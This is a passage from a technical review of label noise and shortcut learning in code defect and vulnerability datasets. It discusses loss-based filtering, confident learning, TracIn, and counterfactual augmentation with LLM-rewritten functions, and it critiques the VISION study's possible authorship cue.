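A high loss shows that an example conflicts with what the model has learned, but the label may still be correct. Suppose a detector has learned to associate the variable name `tmp` with faults. It gives the old version of `clip` a 90% chance of being faulty and the old version of `mean` only 5%, because unchecked divisions also appear in plenty of clean code. Both functions are labelled "faulty", so the loss is 0.11 for `clip` and 3.0 for `mean`. A filter that drops high-loss examples would discard `mean`, which has a real fault, and keep `clip`, where the commit only renamed a variable.

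The main danger of these methods for commit data is that rare but genuine fixes look like errors, while systematic errors that match a shortcut look like good examples. König and colleagues cite experiments in which realistic label noise reduced the recall of defect models more than any other performance measure. A filter that removes unusual fixes could reduce recall further.

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how the type of label noise affects accuracy. They trained models to recognise which of 250 programming problems a Java program solves. When they changed half of the training labels at random, CodeBERT's accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 96.1%. When they changed 40% of the labels but always replaced a given class with the same wrong class, accuracy fell to 85.6%. Pretrained models therefore tolerate a lot of random noise without special training, but systematic noise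 lowers their accuracy much more.

Even after that damage, confident learning restored CodeBERT's accuracy to 94.3%, and TracIn, which removes examples with an unusually strong influence on their own predictions, restored it to 97.1%. Co-teaching reached only 86.3%. But a matrix can still describe these errors, because they depended only on the true class.

Wang and colleagues then tested confident learning and TracIn on 60 functions that Devign labels as vulnerable and that Croft and colleagues had checked by hand. Eleven had wrong labels. With CodeBERT, confident learning found eight of them and wrongly flagged one correct label. TracIn found six and wrongly flagged six. The result for confident learning is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the manual labels follow the most lenient of the published standards. Wang and colleagues also did not test whether removing the flagged functions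 improved a vulnerability detector.

One of their examples shows a systematic error with a low loss. A Java method adds a search condition to a list, but its summary describes a database table. Six people each gave the summary the lowest score, but its loss was the 13th lowest of 100 examples, probably because many summaries in the training data follow the same pattern.

### Adding code with the opposite label

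Counterfactual augmentation targets the shortcut rather than the wrong label. For each training example, it adds a copy with a minimal change that reverses the correct label. Everything else, including names and formatting, then appears equally often under both labels and no longer predicts either. In the earlier example of 10,000 commits, a rename tripled the chance of a fix. Adding a copy with the opposite label for each commit would make that chance 50% with or without a rename.

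Using the versions of a function before and after a fix as twins produces misleading pairs when the commit is tangled, as with the two versions of `clip`. Generating a twin instead can avoid this problem.

In *VISION*, Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025) took 14,944 functions from PrimeVul's "improper input validation" category, only 471 of them vulnerable, and used GPT-4o mini to rewrite each one to add or remove a vulnerability. After discarding failures, they had 13,778 pairs of original and rewritten functions. They trained a graph neural network on different mixtures of original and generated code and tested each resulting model on the same held-out pairs. A pair is reversed if the model misclassifies both functions.

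| Training data, original/generated | Accuracy | Both right | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.1% |
| 90/10 | 86.7% | 74.1% | 0.7% |
| 60/40 | 97.8% | 93.7% | 0.0% |
| 50/50 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 3.8% |
| 0/100 | 79.9% | 41.5% | 0.4% |

Egea and colleagues also grouped the test functions by similarity and measured accuracy on the worst group. With four groups, this accuracy rose from 0.7% without generated code to 85.5% with the even mixture.

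These gains are large, but the generated code introduces a new cue. Because so few of the original functions were vulnerable, GPT-4o mini wrote 13,349 of the 13,778 vulnerable functions and only 429 of the safe ones. A model that recognised only GPT-4o mini's style could label all code in that style vulnerable and everything else safe. Across the whole dataset, it would be 96.9% accurate, with 96.9% of pairs right and 3.1% reversed. These results would be almost the same as the real model's with the even mixture.

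The style is recognisable in the published examples. One generated function has a new parameter called `user_input` and a comment that begins "Introduced vulnerability". Converting the code to graphs may remove comments, but it keeps names.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. The 60/40 model reversed no pairs, so it cannot have relied on authorship alone. Egea and colleagues also repeated examples during training to balance the sources within each class, which weakens the link between authorship and label. But a few hundred functions were repeated many times, and a model could memorise those and use authorship for the rest.

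Results on human-written pairs are far lower. PatchCon, which also learns from pairs, got both versions right in 32.6% of its Linux pairs. The generated pairs may be much easier to tell apart, but differences in the models and data could also explain the gap.

Egea and colleagues could check for the authorship cue by reporting results separately for the 3% of pairs in which the original is the vulnerable version. A model that relies on authorship would do badly on those pairs. Testing on PrimeVul's own before-and-after pairs would remove the cue from the test, since people wrote both versions. The researchers could also remove it from the training data by having GPT-4o mini make a harmless edit to each original, so that GPT-4o mini's style appears equally often in vulnerable and safe code.
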